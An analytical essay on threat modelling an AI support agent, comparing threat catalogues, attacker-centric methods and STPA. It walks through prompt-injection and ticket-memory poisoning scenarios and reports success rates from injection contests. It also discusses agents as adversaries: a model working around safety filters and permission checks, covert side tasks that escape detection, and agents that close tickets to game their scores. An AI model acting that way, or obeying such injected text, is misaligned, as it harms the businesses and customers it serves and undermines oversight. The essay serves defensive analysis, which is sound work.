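| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | Would staff approve something because a ticket sounds convincing? | Yes, if staff act on its tickets |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Could it meet its targets without helping customers? | Yes, if the retailer scores it on closed tickets |

The question about memory is the one the inventory would be least likely to prompt. In the inventory, writing support tickets looked like the mildest of the agent's powers, and one the retailer could usually undo. But if the harness gives the agent a customer's earlier tickets whenever that customer writes again, the ticket system works as the agent's memory. A fraudster could send a friendly email mentioning that "your manager has agreed I don't need to return items for a refund". The agent might summarise this in the ticket,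 where it would look like an established fact. Weeks later, the fraudster would ask for a refund in an email with nothing suspicious in it, and the agent would find the supposed agreement in its own notes.

This shows a theft that the refund limits would never catch, although it doesn't raise the maximum loss. One false refund of $200 a week comes to $10,400 a year without approaching the hourly cap. A filter on incoming email might miss it too, since the first email contains no obvious command and the second is harmless. The retailer would do better to separate customers' claims from staff decisions in its tickets and have the payment service check for a real approval.

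ASI07, on messages between agents, doesn't apply because the retailer's only agent talks to no others. That answer would change if the retailer bought ticketing software with an agent built in. Several other answers depend on facts about accounts, suppliers and connected software that the analysts would have to get from an inventory or something like one. Supporters of catalogues can fairly say that a rough sketch is enough to begin with, and that the questions show which details are worth collecting. For example, the retailer had no particular reason to find out whether the agent reads old tickets until the analysts reached ASI06.

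OWASP's list also includes a principle that goes beyond the usual advice on permissions. Aikido, a security company that summarised the list for developers, calls it "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The retailer could leave the agent's refund permission unchanged but have it prepare the refund for a person to issue whenever it relies on an old ticket.

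### Official support and its limits

In the Australian-led guidance, agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance recommend that organisations planning to deploy an agent carry out threat modelling with up-to-date taxonomies, and they name OWASP's AI security project and MITRE ATLAS as examples. They also want testers to base agent test scenarios on relevant threat models.

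Later in the same document, they concede that catalogues may not fully capture attacks that are unique to agents. They write that threat intelligence on agents is still developing, and that existing frameworks concentrate on the weaknesses of language models while industry reports emphasise the misuse of AI platforms. The frameworks they name are ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models. The criticism applies less clearly to OWASP's separate list for agents, because that list appears only among the further resources at the end of the guidance. The criticism is also a little harsh on ATLAS, which already had some techniques for agents.

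The concession still matters for anyone who starts with a catalogue, because people write entries after someone has discovered a kind of failure, and agents gain new tools and uses faster than committees can publish. An analyst who answers all ten of OWASP's questions may think the analysis is complete, but the list was meant to contain only the ten most critical risks.

### Harm without an attacker

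Anthropic's submission makes a different criticism, which would apply even if a catalogue listed every known attack. Anthropic argues that NIST's documents on securing AI assume harm comes either from an outside attacker or from a person deliberately misusing the system. They have no category for an uncompromised agent that works properly and stays within its permissions but still does harm.

Its main example is a user who tells an agent to delete all of last month's emails and all those from one particular person. The user wants to delete only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. If there were 900 emails from last month and 400 from that person, with 30 in both groups, the agent would delete 1,270 emails instead of 30. The agent's reading is arguably the more literal one. Nobody attacked the agent, no software malfunctioned and the agent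 had permission to delete emails. Anthropic gives two other examples, involving a calendar invitation and employees' salaries, in which an agent finds a route that its user never meant to allow.

Anthropic supports the criticism with a survey of NIST's documents:

- The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2) excludes failures that come from design flaws.
- The draft guidance on misuse (AI 800-1) excludes accidental harm to public safety.
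- The first draft of the generative AI profile (AI 600-1) named misaligned goals as a risk, but the final version dropped the wording.
- The guide to incident response (SP 800-61) gives seven examples of incidents, and each begins with the words "an attacker".

Anthropic accepts that each of these choices was reasonable for its own document, but objects that together they leave out the agent as a source of harm.

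The survey is convincing about those documents, but Anthropic overstates the case in places. It says that SP 800-61 defines an incident as an event that threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". The definition also counts violations of security policies and acceptable use policies, which an agent could commit without an attacker. The deleted emails are a loss of availability by any ordinary reading, so the only condition in Anthropic's version that they don't meet is the lack of lawful authority. NIST's older general guide to risk assessment includes accidents and errors among its threat sources. NIST had also named uncompromised models as a separate kind of risk in the request that Anthropic was answering. It described the danger in terms of confidentiality, availability and integrity, though, which Anthropic considers too narrow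 for harm done through actions in the world.

Anthropic also calls such harm "the central case" for agents that take consequential actions. It supports this with examples but gives no figures on how often agents cause harm in this way compared with attackers. It also asks NIST to develop a shared vocabulary precise enough to compare failures across systems. That is one of the main purposes of a catalogue, so Anthropic isn't rejecting catalogues.

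NIST published a summary of all the responses to its request in May. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, report wide agreement both that agents present novel threats and that the fundamental principles of cyber security remain relevant but need adapting for agents. The summary covers only the opinions of people who chose to respond. It gives reason to add to existing catalogues, but not to discard them.

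### How far newer catalogues fill the gap

Defenders of catalogues can point out that some newer ones already include failures without an attacker. Microsoft's taxonomy, published almost a year before Anthropic's submission, lists the misinterpretation of instructions among its safety failures, which fits the deleted emails exactly. ATLAS does not cover that incident because it describes what adversaries do. MAESTRO mostly covers attacks but also includes misaligned goals that spread from one agent to others.

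OWASP's list falls in between. At least four of its ten entries (goal hijack, supply chain, memory poisoning and communication between agents) assume that someone has planted, forged or compromised something. The entry on tool misuse is broader. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* lists the causes of tool misuse as ambiguous prompts, excess privilege and poisoned inputs, and the email request was ambiguous.

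The entry on rogue agents covers misaligned agents as well as compromised ones. Aikido's summary gives the example of an agent that deletes backups after being told to reduce costs. Zealynx, another security company, applies the entry to a customer-support agent that is scored on how many tickets it resolves and closes them after giving only partial answers. The retailer could easily create that problem for itself. But neither example resembles the email request, where the agent misunderstood an instruction rather than pursuing a badly chosen target.

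US agencies have since started to fill the gap in official terminology. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) uses "super intelligence" (SI) where NIST earlier wrote "artificial intelligence", and defines SI agents in much the same way as AI agents. It introduces the "SI control incident", in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. A footnote explains that the agent is the source of a control incident, whereas information or a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Unauthorised payments can count as a control incident even if no computer system has been breached.

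The new category excludes prompt injection, because the agencies treat the attacker's text as an instruction. It may also exclude the deleted emails, because the user did tell the agent to delete messages. That case would count only if what the user meant amounts to an "implicit" policy and the loss was significant. The document is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says its practices may also apply to those who deploy them. SP 800-61 has not changed yet, but NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, lists an update as future work.

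Even a catalogue with the right heading gives limited help with this kind of harm. An entry on memory poisoning describes a mechanism, so an analyst knows where to look and what to change, but "misinterpretation of instructions" could refer to almost anything an agent does. Suppose a manager at the retailer writes one evening, "Refund the March orders and the kettle orders", meaning only kettles ordered in March. If there were 1,500 March orders and 200 kettle orders, with 40 in both groups, the manager wants 40 refunds and the agent tries to make 1,660. The hourly cap would stop it at 600 by morning, and at least 560 of those would be wrong. The catalogue could prompt the analysts to look for ambiguous requests, but they would need to know how the retailer's managers write to the agent to find this one.

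## The case for starting with the attacker

The retailer can't tell from a threat catalogue alone who would bother to attack its support agent or what they would hope to gain. An attacker-centric analysis starts with those two questions.

### The argument

A power cut doesn't choose its victims, but an attacker does. Somebody has to want something the retailer has, be able to try for it and expect the result to be worth the effort. A thief who cares only about money will attack roughly when

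P(success) × gain > cost of trying + P(getting caught) × penalty

and a defender can work on any of these terms. Deleting old customer records lowers the gain, for example, and better logs raise the chance of catching the thief.

The attacker's aim also affects which permissions most need protection. A fraudster seeking $200 refunds has little use for the retailer's list of 80,000 customers, though a competitor would want it. Analysts who rank the agent's permissions by potential harm would put the customer database first, but if only fraudsters are interested in this retailer, it should probably secure refunds first.

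Unlike accidents, attackers react to defences. If the retailer blocks the cheapest way in, a determined thief tries the next cheapest. A control is therefore worth only as much as it raises the cost of the cheapest route, which may be nothing if another route costs the same. But the retailer can stop spending once every route costs more than the attacker would gain. It would struggle to find such a stopping point using an inventory or a catalogue.

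### Tools for studying attackers

The simplest tool is an attacker profile, which briefly describes what an attacker wants, what skills, money and access they start with, and how much they mind getting caught. One profile for the support agent might describe a customer with several real orders and no technical skill who wants refunds without returning anything.

In 2011, researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin divided an intrusion into seven stages, which they called the kill chain. The attacker researches the target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs software, sets up remote control and finally does what they came to do. A defender who breaks the chain at any stage stops the attack. Prompt injection can shorten the chain. The agent already has access to the retailer's systems, so the attacker may not need to install software or set up remote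 control, leaving the retailer fewer chances to notice the attack.

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue links techniques to the named groups that have used them, so analysts can also use it to study particular attackers. A bank can look up groups that attack banks and test its defences against the techniques they use. The retailer would get less from this, since a customer who cheats on refunds doesn't belong to any such group.

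PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, is a fuller method that Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana set out in a 2015 book. In the first three of its seven stages, analysts define the business's objectives, define the technical scope, and break the application into parts. They study likely threats only in the fourth stage, using intelligence about current attacks. In the last three, they look for weaknesses, model and simulate attacks, and estimate the business impact. Even a method named after attack simulation therefore begins with objectives and a description of the system, which counts against starting with the attacker but not against letting the attacker guide the later stages.

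### An attack tree for the customer database

The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised attack trees in a 1999 article. The attacker's goal goes at the root, and the ways of achieving it branch off below. At some branching points any one option is enough, while at others the attacker has to complete every step. If analysts estimate what each step costs, they can add up the costs where every step is required and take the cheapest option where one is enough. The costs in this tree for the support agent are invented.

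- Obtain the customer database (any one route is enough)
  - Misuse the agent: $3,510 (every step is necessary)
    - Get text in front of the agent: $10
    - Find wording that the model obeys: $3,000
    - Get the records out of the company: $500
  - Pay an employee to copy the database: $10,000
  - Use the agent's database credential directly: $20,000 (every step is necessary)
    - Obtain the credential: $15,000
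    - Connect to the database from outside: $5,000
  - Compromise a company that supplies one of the agent's tools: $40,000

If stolen records sell for ten cents each, the database is worth $8,000 to a thief, and misusing the agent is the only profitable way to steal it. Suppose the retailer then has the database return only the record of the customer whose ticket is open. The thief can no longer get the whole database through the agent, and the cheapest remaining route costs $10,000. A thief who wanted to sell the records would give up, and spending more on securing the agent would add no protection against that thief.

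This result depends heavily on guesses about the attacker. An extortionist who expects $50,000 for keeping the records private would find every route profitable. If the supplier serves 100 retailers and the attacker wants all their data, the supplier route costs $400 per retailer, which makes it the cheapest on the tree.

The tree includes bribing an employee, a route that an inventory of the agent would leave out because it doesn't involve the agent. But to draw the first branch, the analysts had to know that the agent can both read customer records and send email. They also had to choose the goal at the root, and they would need a different tree for a vandal who wants to make the agent useless.

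### Who would attack an agent

*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI search company Perplexity's response to NIST's 2026 request, sorts an agent's adversaries by what they control. It lists people who supply content, people who supply components, attackers on the network, insiders, and anyone with access to a user's device. Network and device attackers threaten almost any online service. Four other kinds of attacker pose threats more specific to the support agent.

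Someone who writes text that the agent reads may have no connection with the retailer, and doesn't have to pick a particular victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. A small retailer may therefore be at risk even if no one would bother to single it out.

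A dishonest user deals with the agent openly and wants something they aren't entitled to. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier public contest, gives the example of a user who got an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. The support agent's customers are users who also write the content it reads, because it reads their emails. The retailer has more ways to deter customers than to deter strangers, since it has their order history and can close their accounts.

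An attacker who compromises a tool supplier may never deal with the retailer directly. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that researchers at the security company ESET found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. The retailer can profile its own customers quite well, but it knows much less about who might want to attack its suppliers.

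An insider, such as a support manager who can edit the agent's instructions, starts with access that outsiders would first have to obtain. Li and colleagues' description of insiders also covers developers who introduce weaknesses by mistake. That stretches the idea of an adversary, because a careless developer has no aim for analysts to identify.

### How often attacks succeed

The chance of success has the best data of any term in the attacker's calculation. Much of that data comes from contests run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI developers.

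Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task. Participants wrote text for one place that an attacker could plausibly control, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded most often against agents that call tools, as the support agent does, with a rate of 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents operating a graphical interface and 2.5% for programming agents.

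Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, which real attackers would usually have to find out. But a skilled attacker could exceed these rates, because they average over beginners, experts and failed experiments. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, success rates ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks in that set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

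Skill was also concentrated in a few participants. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of the five each came from a single participant. This supports starting with the attacker, because one expert may pose a greater threat to the retailer than hundreds of amateurs.

The headline rates also understate some harm, because they usually count a harmful action only if the agent also conceals it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. If the support agent emailed the customer database to a thief, the thief would still have the records even if the agent then told the retailer.

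Gray Swan has held the contest repeatedly in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and developers now use its attacks to test new models. Anthropic's September system card gives results for Fable 5.1 against several kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Setting | Successful attempts, no dedicated safeguards | With dedicated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks saved from earlier contests | Mixed | 0.1% | Not tested |
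| Automated attacker | Programming | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Stronger automated attacker | Programming | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Automated attacker | Graphical interface | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Attacks developed against an older Claude model | Web browser | 2.64% | 0% |

The programming results differ most. Saved contest attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.3% of programming cases even with 15 tries, while the stronger automated attacker succeeded on more than half of its single attempts. Gray Swan had trained that attacker on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, which Anthropic calls a highly permissive threat model. All its successes came when a safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A retailer that considered only the newest model's robustness would miss the older model's weakness.

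Tests from other sources use different attacks, so nobody can rank models by comparing their results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded in about 3% to 4% of OpenAI's August tests on three versions of GPT-5.6. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found an average success rate of 19.6% across mostly older models, and newer models weren't consistently safer.

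How to interpret an attack's success rate depends on what the attacker wants. In INFUSE, attackers took control of Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but its score for completing the user's own task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. That drop would serve an attacker who wanted disruption.

### Why persistence matters

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

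1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts. The support agent reads any email that reaches its mailbox, so making 100 attempts may take little more effort than making one.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula usually gives higher figures than testers measure. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* for Claude Opus 4.5, VentureBeat for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.

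| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The difference arises mainly because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding against half of all agents and no chance against the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on each agent succeeds against only 43% of them. In Anthropic's programming test, the weaker automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and succeeded 9.26% of the time overall. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would almost certainly have succeeded at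 least once in all 40 scenarios, but it failed in nine.

Learning has the opposite effect. If an attacker's chance of success is 1% per attempt for the first 50 attempts and 3% for the next 50, the chance of at least one success is 87%, compared with 63% if the rate had stayed at 1%. Gray Swan's participants could learn in this way by adapting an approach that worked on one model for use on others.

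Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice the attack, as Anthropic points out. Suppose the retailer has a 5% chance of spotting and blocking the attacker after each failure. The attacker's chance of success over 100 attempts falls from 63% to about 17%. Halving the success rate of each attempt, without any detection, would reduce it to 39%. For this retailer, alerts on failed attacks could help more than a somewhat better model.

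Detection helps less if the attacker sends one email to each of a thousand companies, because each company sees only one attempt. At a 1% success rate, the attacker can expect about ten successes, whether or not the attempts are independent.

A long run of failed attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.05%, but only for attackers like those who tried. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on 6,000 failed attempts against an AI assistant, wrote that they gave no guarantee against a more sophisticated attack. Despite those failures, he advised against using an agent where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

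### Whether attacking agents pays

In its March 2026 submission to NIST, Anthropic wrote that most attackers could still make more money from phishing or ransomware than from targeting AI agents. It expected this to change as companies gave agents more valuable data and greater powers. An analyst who accepted that view in March might reasonably have ranked criminal attacks on the support agent fairly low.

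Google's evidence from the preceding months was broadly consistent with it. Its researchers searched saved copies of public web pages for known kinds of prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports they found harmless pranks, attempts to influence search results and some malicious attacks. Malicious attacks grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Google's post as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, but those responsible seemed mostly to be individuals experimenting or playing pranks. The search didn't cover private email, the support agent's main source of outside text.

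By the summer, criminals were taking more interest. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. These reports support Anthropic's prediction, but they don't show that attacking agents had become more profitable than phishing. Zscaler, which sells security products, also has a reason to publicise the threat.

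The more practical lesson for the retailer is that a profile can go out of date within months. If the retailer had decided in March that criminals wouldn't bother with agents, it would have needed to reconsider by August, even if the agent's permissions hadn't changed.

Defenders can also start by assuming the wrong motive. Google's researchers found websites designed to make visitors' AI assistants delete all the files on the visitors' computers. The people who made the sites had nothing obvious to gain, so an analyst who assumed that attackers want money would have missed this threat. Adam Shostack, who writes on threat modelling, is also sceptical of starting with attackers.

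### When the agent is the adversary

Some AI developers and researchers propose treating the agent itself as a possible adversary. They assume it might have aims its owner doesn't share, then ask what it could do and whether the safeguards would hold if it tried to get around them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies this kind of threat model to the company's own models. It considers separately whether the models have strong covert abilities, whether they are likely to be misaligned (to have harmful aims or tendencies their developers didn't intend), and whether safeguards would limit the damage.

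The first two questions resemble the capability and intent in a human attacker's profile. Asking about capability works well for agents, and it leads to stricter tests than looking for accidents does. A confused agent might hit the refund cap by chance, while a hostile one would look for a way around it.

Asking about motive works much less well. The support agent can't spend stolen refunds and has no reason to fear prison, so the thief's calculation doesn't apply to it. The misconduct developers have seen doesn't fit the profile of an enemy very well either. Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In those cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. That is only moderately reassuring, because Anthropic also found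 the model unusually good at completing covert side tasks without detection.

If analysts don't know what goals an agent might have, the cautious assumption is that it could do anything within its reach. They then need a list of what it can reach, which is where the asset-centric approach starts.

Accidents don't involve a motive. Li and colleagues warn that an agent recovering from a fault may repeat an action or act on outdated information. A duplicate refund costs the retailer as much as a fraudulent one, but no attacker profile would lead anyone to check for it.

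## The case for starting with the system or its losses

Analysts who drew a diagram of the refund process would probably notice the risk of duplicate refunds, because they would have to show how the agent learns that a payment has gone through. Adam Shostack, who writes about threat modelling, would have them start with such a diagram of the software. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, would have them first list the losses the retailer can't accept, then model how people and software together are supposed to prevent them.

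### Drawing the software first

In *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, Shostack argues that there is "no direct line from assets to threats". Analysts who know that the retailer values its customer records still need another method, such as STRIDE, to work out how those records might get out. At best, Shostack says, a discussion of assets gives them a list of things to look for in a model of the software, so they might as well start by making the model. He accepts that assets can help people rank threats, but they can do that later.

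Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* reduces the process to four questions: what the team is working on, what could go wrong, how to respond, and whether the team did a good job. Analysts often answer the first question with a data flow diagram. The guide lists OCTAVE and attack trees as deprecated.

Shostack tests his argument on a retail bank, which should suit an asset-centric analysis because everyone agrees that the asset is money. Money moves from one account to another only in the bank's general ledger, so an analyst might start there and trace every system that has access to it. These systems include the website that shows customers their balances, the card systems and the links to other banks. Even the tax calculators can often move money, because they handle compulsory withholding. Apart from staff computers, the trace covers almost everything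 the bank runs. The analyst ends up with a model of the software. Drawing that model directly would have taken less work, because the analyst would not have needed people to explain the business processes.

The example is better evidence about the effort of tracing than about its results. The analyst who followed the money got a usable model and learned things about the business that a software diagram might lack. Tracing would take much less time for an agent with six capabilities than for a bank. Shostack's objection is to lists of valuable things, and it applies less to an inventory of the support agent's tools, accounts and destinations, which already describes much of the system, than to a list containing only "money" and "customer records".

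### Builders and buyers

Gunnar Peterson, who reviewed Shostack's book on threat modelling, did not object to software companies starting with software. He thought it worked less well for a financial institution, a supply chain or a healthcare company. There, he found it easier to make progress by discussing accounts, confidential data and suppliers' access. More of the organisation could take part, and analysts could more easily connect a threat to its effect on the business.

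Shostack replied that "it depends who you are". A consultant working with senior managers may have to start with where the money is, because those managers don't know how their systems fit together. People who build or operate software should start with the software, which they know best. He agreed with Peterson that assets help connect threats to business impact, but in his experience people bring them up after someone has found a problem in the software.

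A retailer that buys a support agent is closer to Peterson's healthcare company. Its staff know about orders, refunds and customers, but they didn't train the model and may not have written the harness, so Shostack's advice to start with the software you know is little help. The retailer does know some things the supplier doesn't, such as which account the agent uses and who acts on its tickets. It could ask the supplier for a diagram of the product and add these connections itself. If the supplier refused, the retailer would do better to start with its money and customer records than to guess how the software works.

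### How STPA works

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), comes from safety engineering, where analysts use it on systems such as aircraft. It treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen even when every component works as designed, if the components interact badly, so preventing component failures isn't enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend STPA and its security version, STPA-Sec, for both running and proposed agent systems.

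Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, describe four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** Stakeholders say what they value, and analysts turn each value into a loss. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Engineers at a nuclear plant can't control the wind, but they can control the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint that the system must enforce.
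2. **Control structure.** Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process. It shows commands going down and feedback coming up. Each controller, whether a person or a program, has a "process model", which is its current picture of what it controls.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, analysts consider four possibilities: the controller fails to give it when needed, gives it when it would cause harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
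4. **Loss scenarios.** Analysts work out why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe command might not take effect.

STPA-Sec uses the same steps, but its last step also includes deliberate attacks among the causes. Young and Leveson's *Systems thinking for safety and security* moves the focus from the threat to the system structure that made it possible for the threat to succeed. The retailer can therefore work out how to prevent a wrongful refund without first deciding whether it would come from a thief or a software bug. Supporters of inventories claim a similar advantage for limits on what an agent can reach.

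### STPA applied to a refund

For refunds, the retailer's owners value its money and its customers value prompt payment. The two losses are therefore that the retailer pays money it doesn't owe, or that a customer doesn't receive money they are owed. The corresponding hazards are that the system pays a refund to someone who isn't entitled to it, and that a valid refund is still unpaid after the promised date.

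In the control structure, managers set the agent's instructions and can pause the agent. The agent orders refunds from the payment service, which pays customers and sends the agent each result. The agent also checks the customer database to see whether an item has come back. Managers see the refund total each morning.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for "issue a refund" | Resulting hazard |
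|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent wrongly rejects a valid claim | A valid refund remains unpaid |
| Given when it causes harm | The agent refunds someone who never bought the item | Someone receives money without a right to it |
| Wrong time or order | The agent refunds an item before the warehouse receives it | Someone receives money without a right to it |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent stops a batch of 300 refunds when it reaches the hourly cap of 50, and never resumes | 250 valid refunds remain unpaid |

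A single refund has no duration, so the last row only makes sense for a batch.

The row on timing shows how analysts get from an unsafe action to its cause. Suppose the customer database marks an item as returned when the customer prints a postage label, before the warehouse has scanned the parcel. The agent sees "returned" and requests a refund. The payment service finds a valid token and an amount under $200, and pays. Nothing has malfunctioned, but a customer who forgets to post the parcel still gets the money, and a thief who discovers the gap can exploit it. The retailer can prevent both by making the payment service wait for the warehouse scan. An analyst using the inventory would see that the agent reads the database, but would have no particular reason to ask when the "returned" mark appears.

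Two rows concern refunds that the agent should have issued but didn't. They show a gap in the argument for starting with permissions. An agent's reach limits the harm it can do by acting, but the agent can also cause a loss by doing nothing, and removing permissions doesn't limit that loss and may increase it. If the retailer lowered the cap from 50 refunds an hour to 10, and 30 customers an hour made valid claims during a busy four-hour evening, 80 customers would still be waiting at the end. Analysts using STPA would record that delay alongside the reduction in possible theft.

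The diagram also shows that managers can pause the agent at any time but get no feedback overnight that would prompt them to do so. An alert would help only if it arrived quickly. With a cap of 50 refunds in any 60 minutes, the retailer could lose $10,000 if the alert took 30 minutes to reach a manager and the manager took another 30 to pause the agent. Without an alert, the retailer could lose the full $120,000 before morning.

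### What STPA has found in other agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the steps to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. Nobody attacked the agent, and it needed all three tools for the job.

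Because Doshi and colleagues counted the other people at the meeting as stakeholders, they found a second possible loss, which is that those people might not hear about the change in time. They turned both losses into rules for software outside the model to enforce. One rule keeps private details out of emails to people who shouldn't see them. The other requires the agent to email every attendee immediately after changing an event. Least privilege has no equivalent of the second rule because it only limits what an agent may do. Their paper also mentions the cautious option of blocking email once the agent has listed events. That would protect the private appointment, but an agent that had to read the calendar to find the clash couldn't then send the required notice.

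Doshi and colleagues checked the rules in a formal model, using software to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software quickly found leaks of private data when the rules were absent, but none when they were in place, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people under the rules. They haven't yet built the rules into a working agent, and the guarantee depends on private data being labeled correctly. An inventory could also have revealed the leak, because it would show that the agent reads private events and sends email. It would be much less likely to reveal the missing notice.

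In a larger study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct a typical arrangement for an AI company's internal coding agent, then applied STPA and two related methods to it. Their STPA analysis showed that delays in monitoring or decision-making can make a correct intervention useless, as when someone stops an agent after it has done the damage. A method for studying everyday variation in work showed that safeguards could weaken together through small, reasonable adjustments, such as extra exceptions to access rules. They also noticed that published company frameworks name someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can reduce it.

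Carlucci and colleagues say that tests of the model alone would have missed these problems, which is plausible because none of them is a property of the model. But they didn't compare their results with those from an inventory or a threat catalogue, and they had no operational data to confirm that the problems occur in practice. They acknowledge that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards.

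People who use a language model to help with STPA also need to consider the hazards of that tool. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that carries out safety analyses. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call, a report sent out with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. If the retailer's analysts gave such a tool the supplier's description of the agent, they would have to trust whoever wrote that description.

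### How much STPA-Sec missed in a war game

The Software Engineering Institute, which developed OCTAVE, has tested how well STPA-Sec prepares defenders. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) describe an exercise about an AI agent that helps one person supervise a group of surveillance drones guarding a base. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose countermeasures. The attackers used a modified version of it and knew less about the system.

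Both teams listed the same four losses, though the defenders put death or injury first and the attackers put sensitive information first. They also identified most of the same hazards. Some agreement was likely, because the teams used versions of the same method. Walsh and colleagues explain that hazards don't depend on how engineers implement a system. This is useful for agents, because a list of losses and hazards can remain valid after a supplier changes a tool, while an inventory may become outdated.

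They agreed much less about attacks. The attackers devised 21, and the defenders had failed to anticipate 11 of them (52%). Ten of the 21 (48%) at least partly succeeded. The drones would leave their route to investigate ambiguous signals, so in one successful attack the attackers created such signals to draw a drone away from the real intruders. The defenders had no countermeasure. The drone was doing what its designers intended, which is the kind of problem STPA is supposed to expose.

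Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks, and the defenders did anticipate ten, though they missed half the attacks. No team tried another method, so the exercise doesn't show whether a threat catalogue would have done better. The missed attacks are a reason to be careful with the *STPA Handbook*'s claim that the theory behind STPA leaves out no causes of accidents, because people applying the theory may still overlook causes it covers.

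*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, leaves open whether the usefulness of Leveson's theory carries over to AI. It also warns that people may take passing such an analysis as proof that a system is safe. This danger grows as the analysis becomes more detailed.

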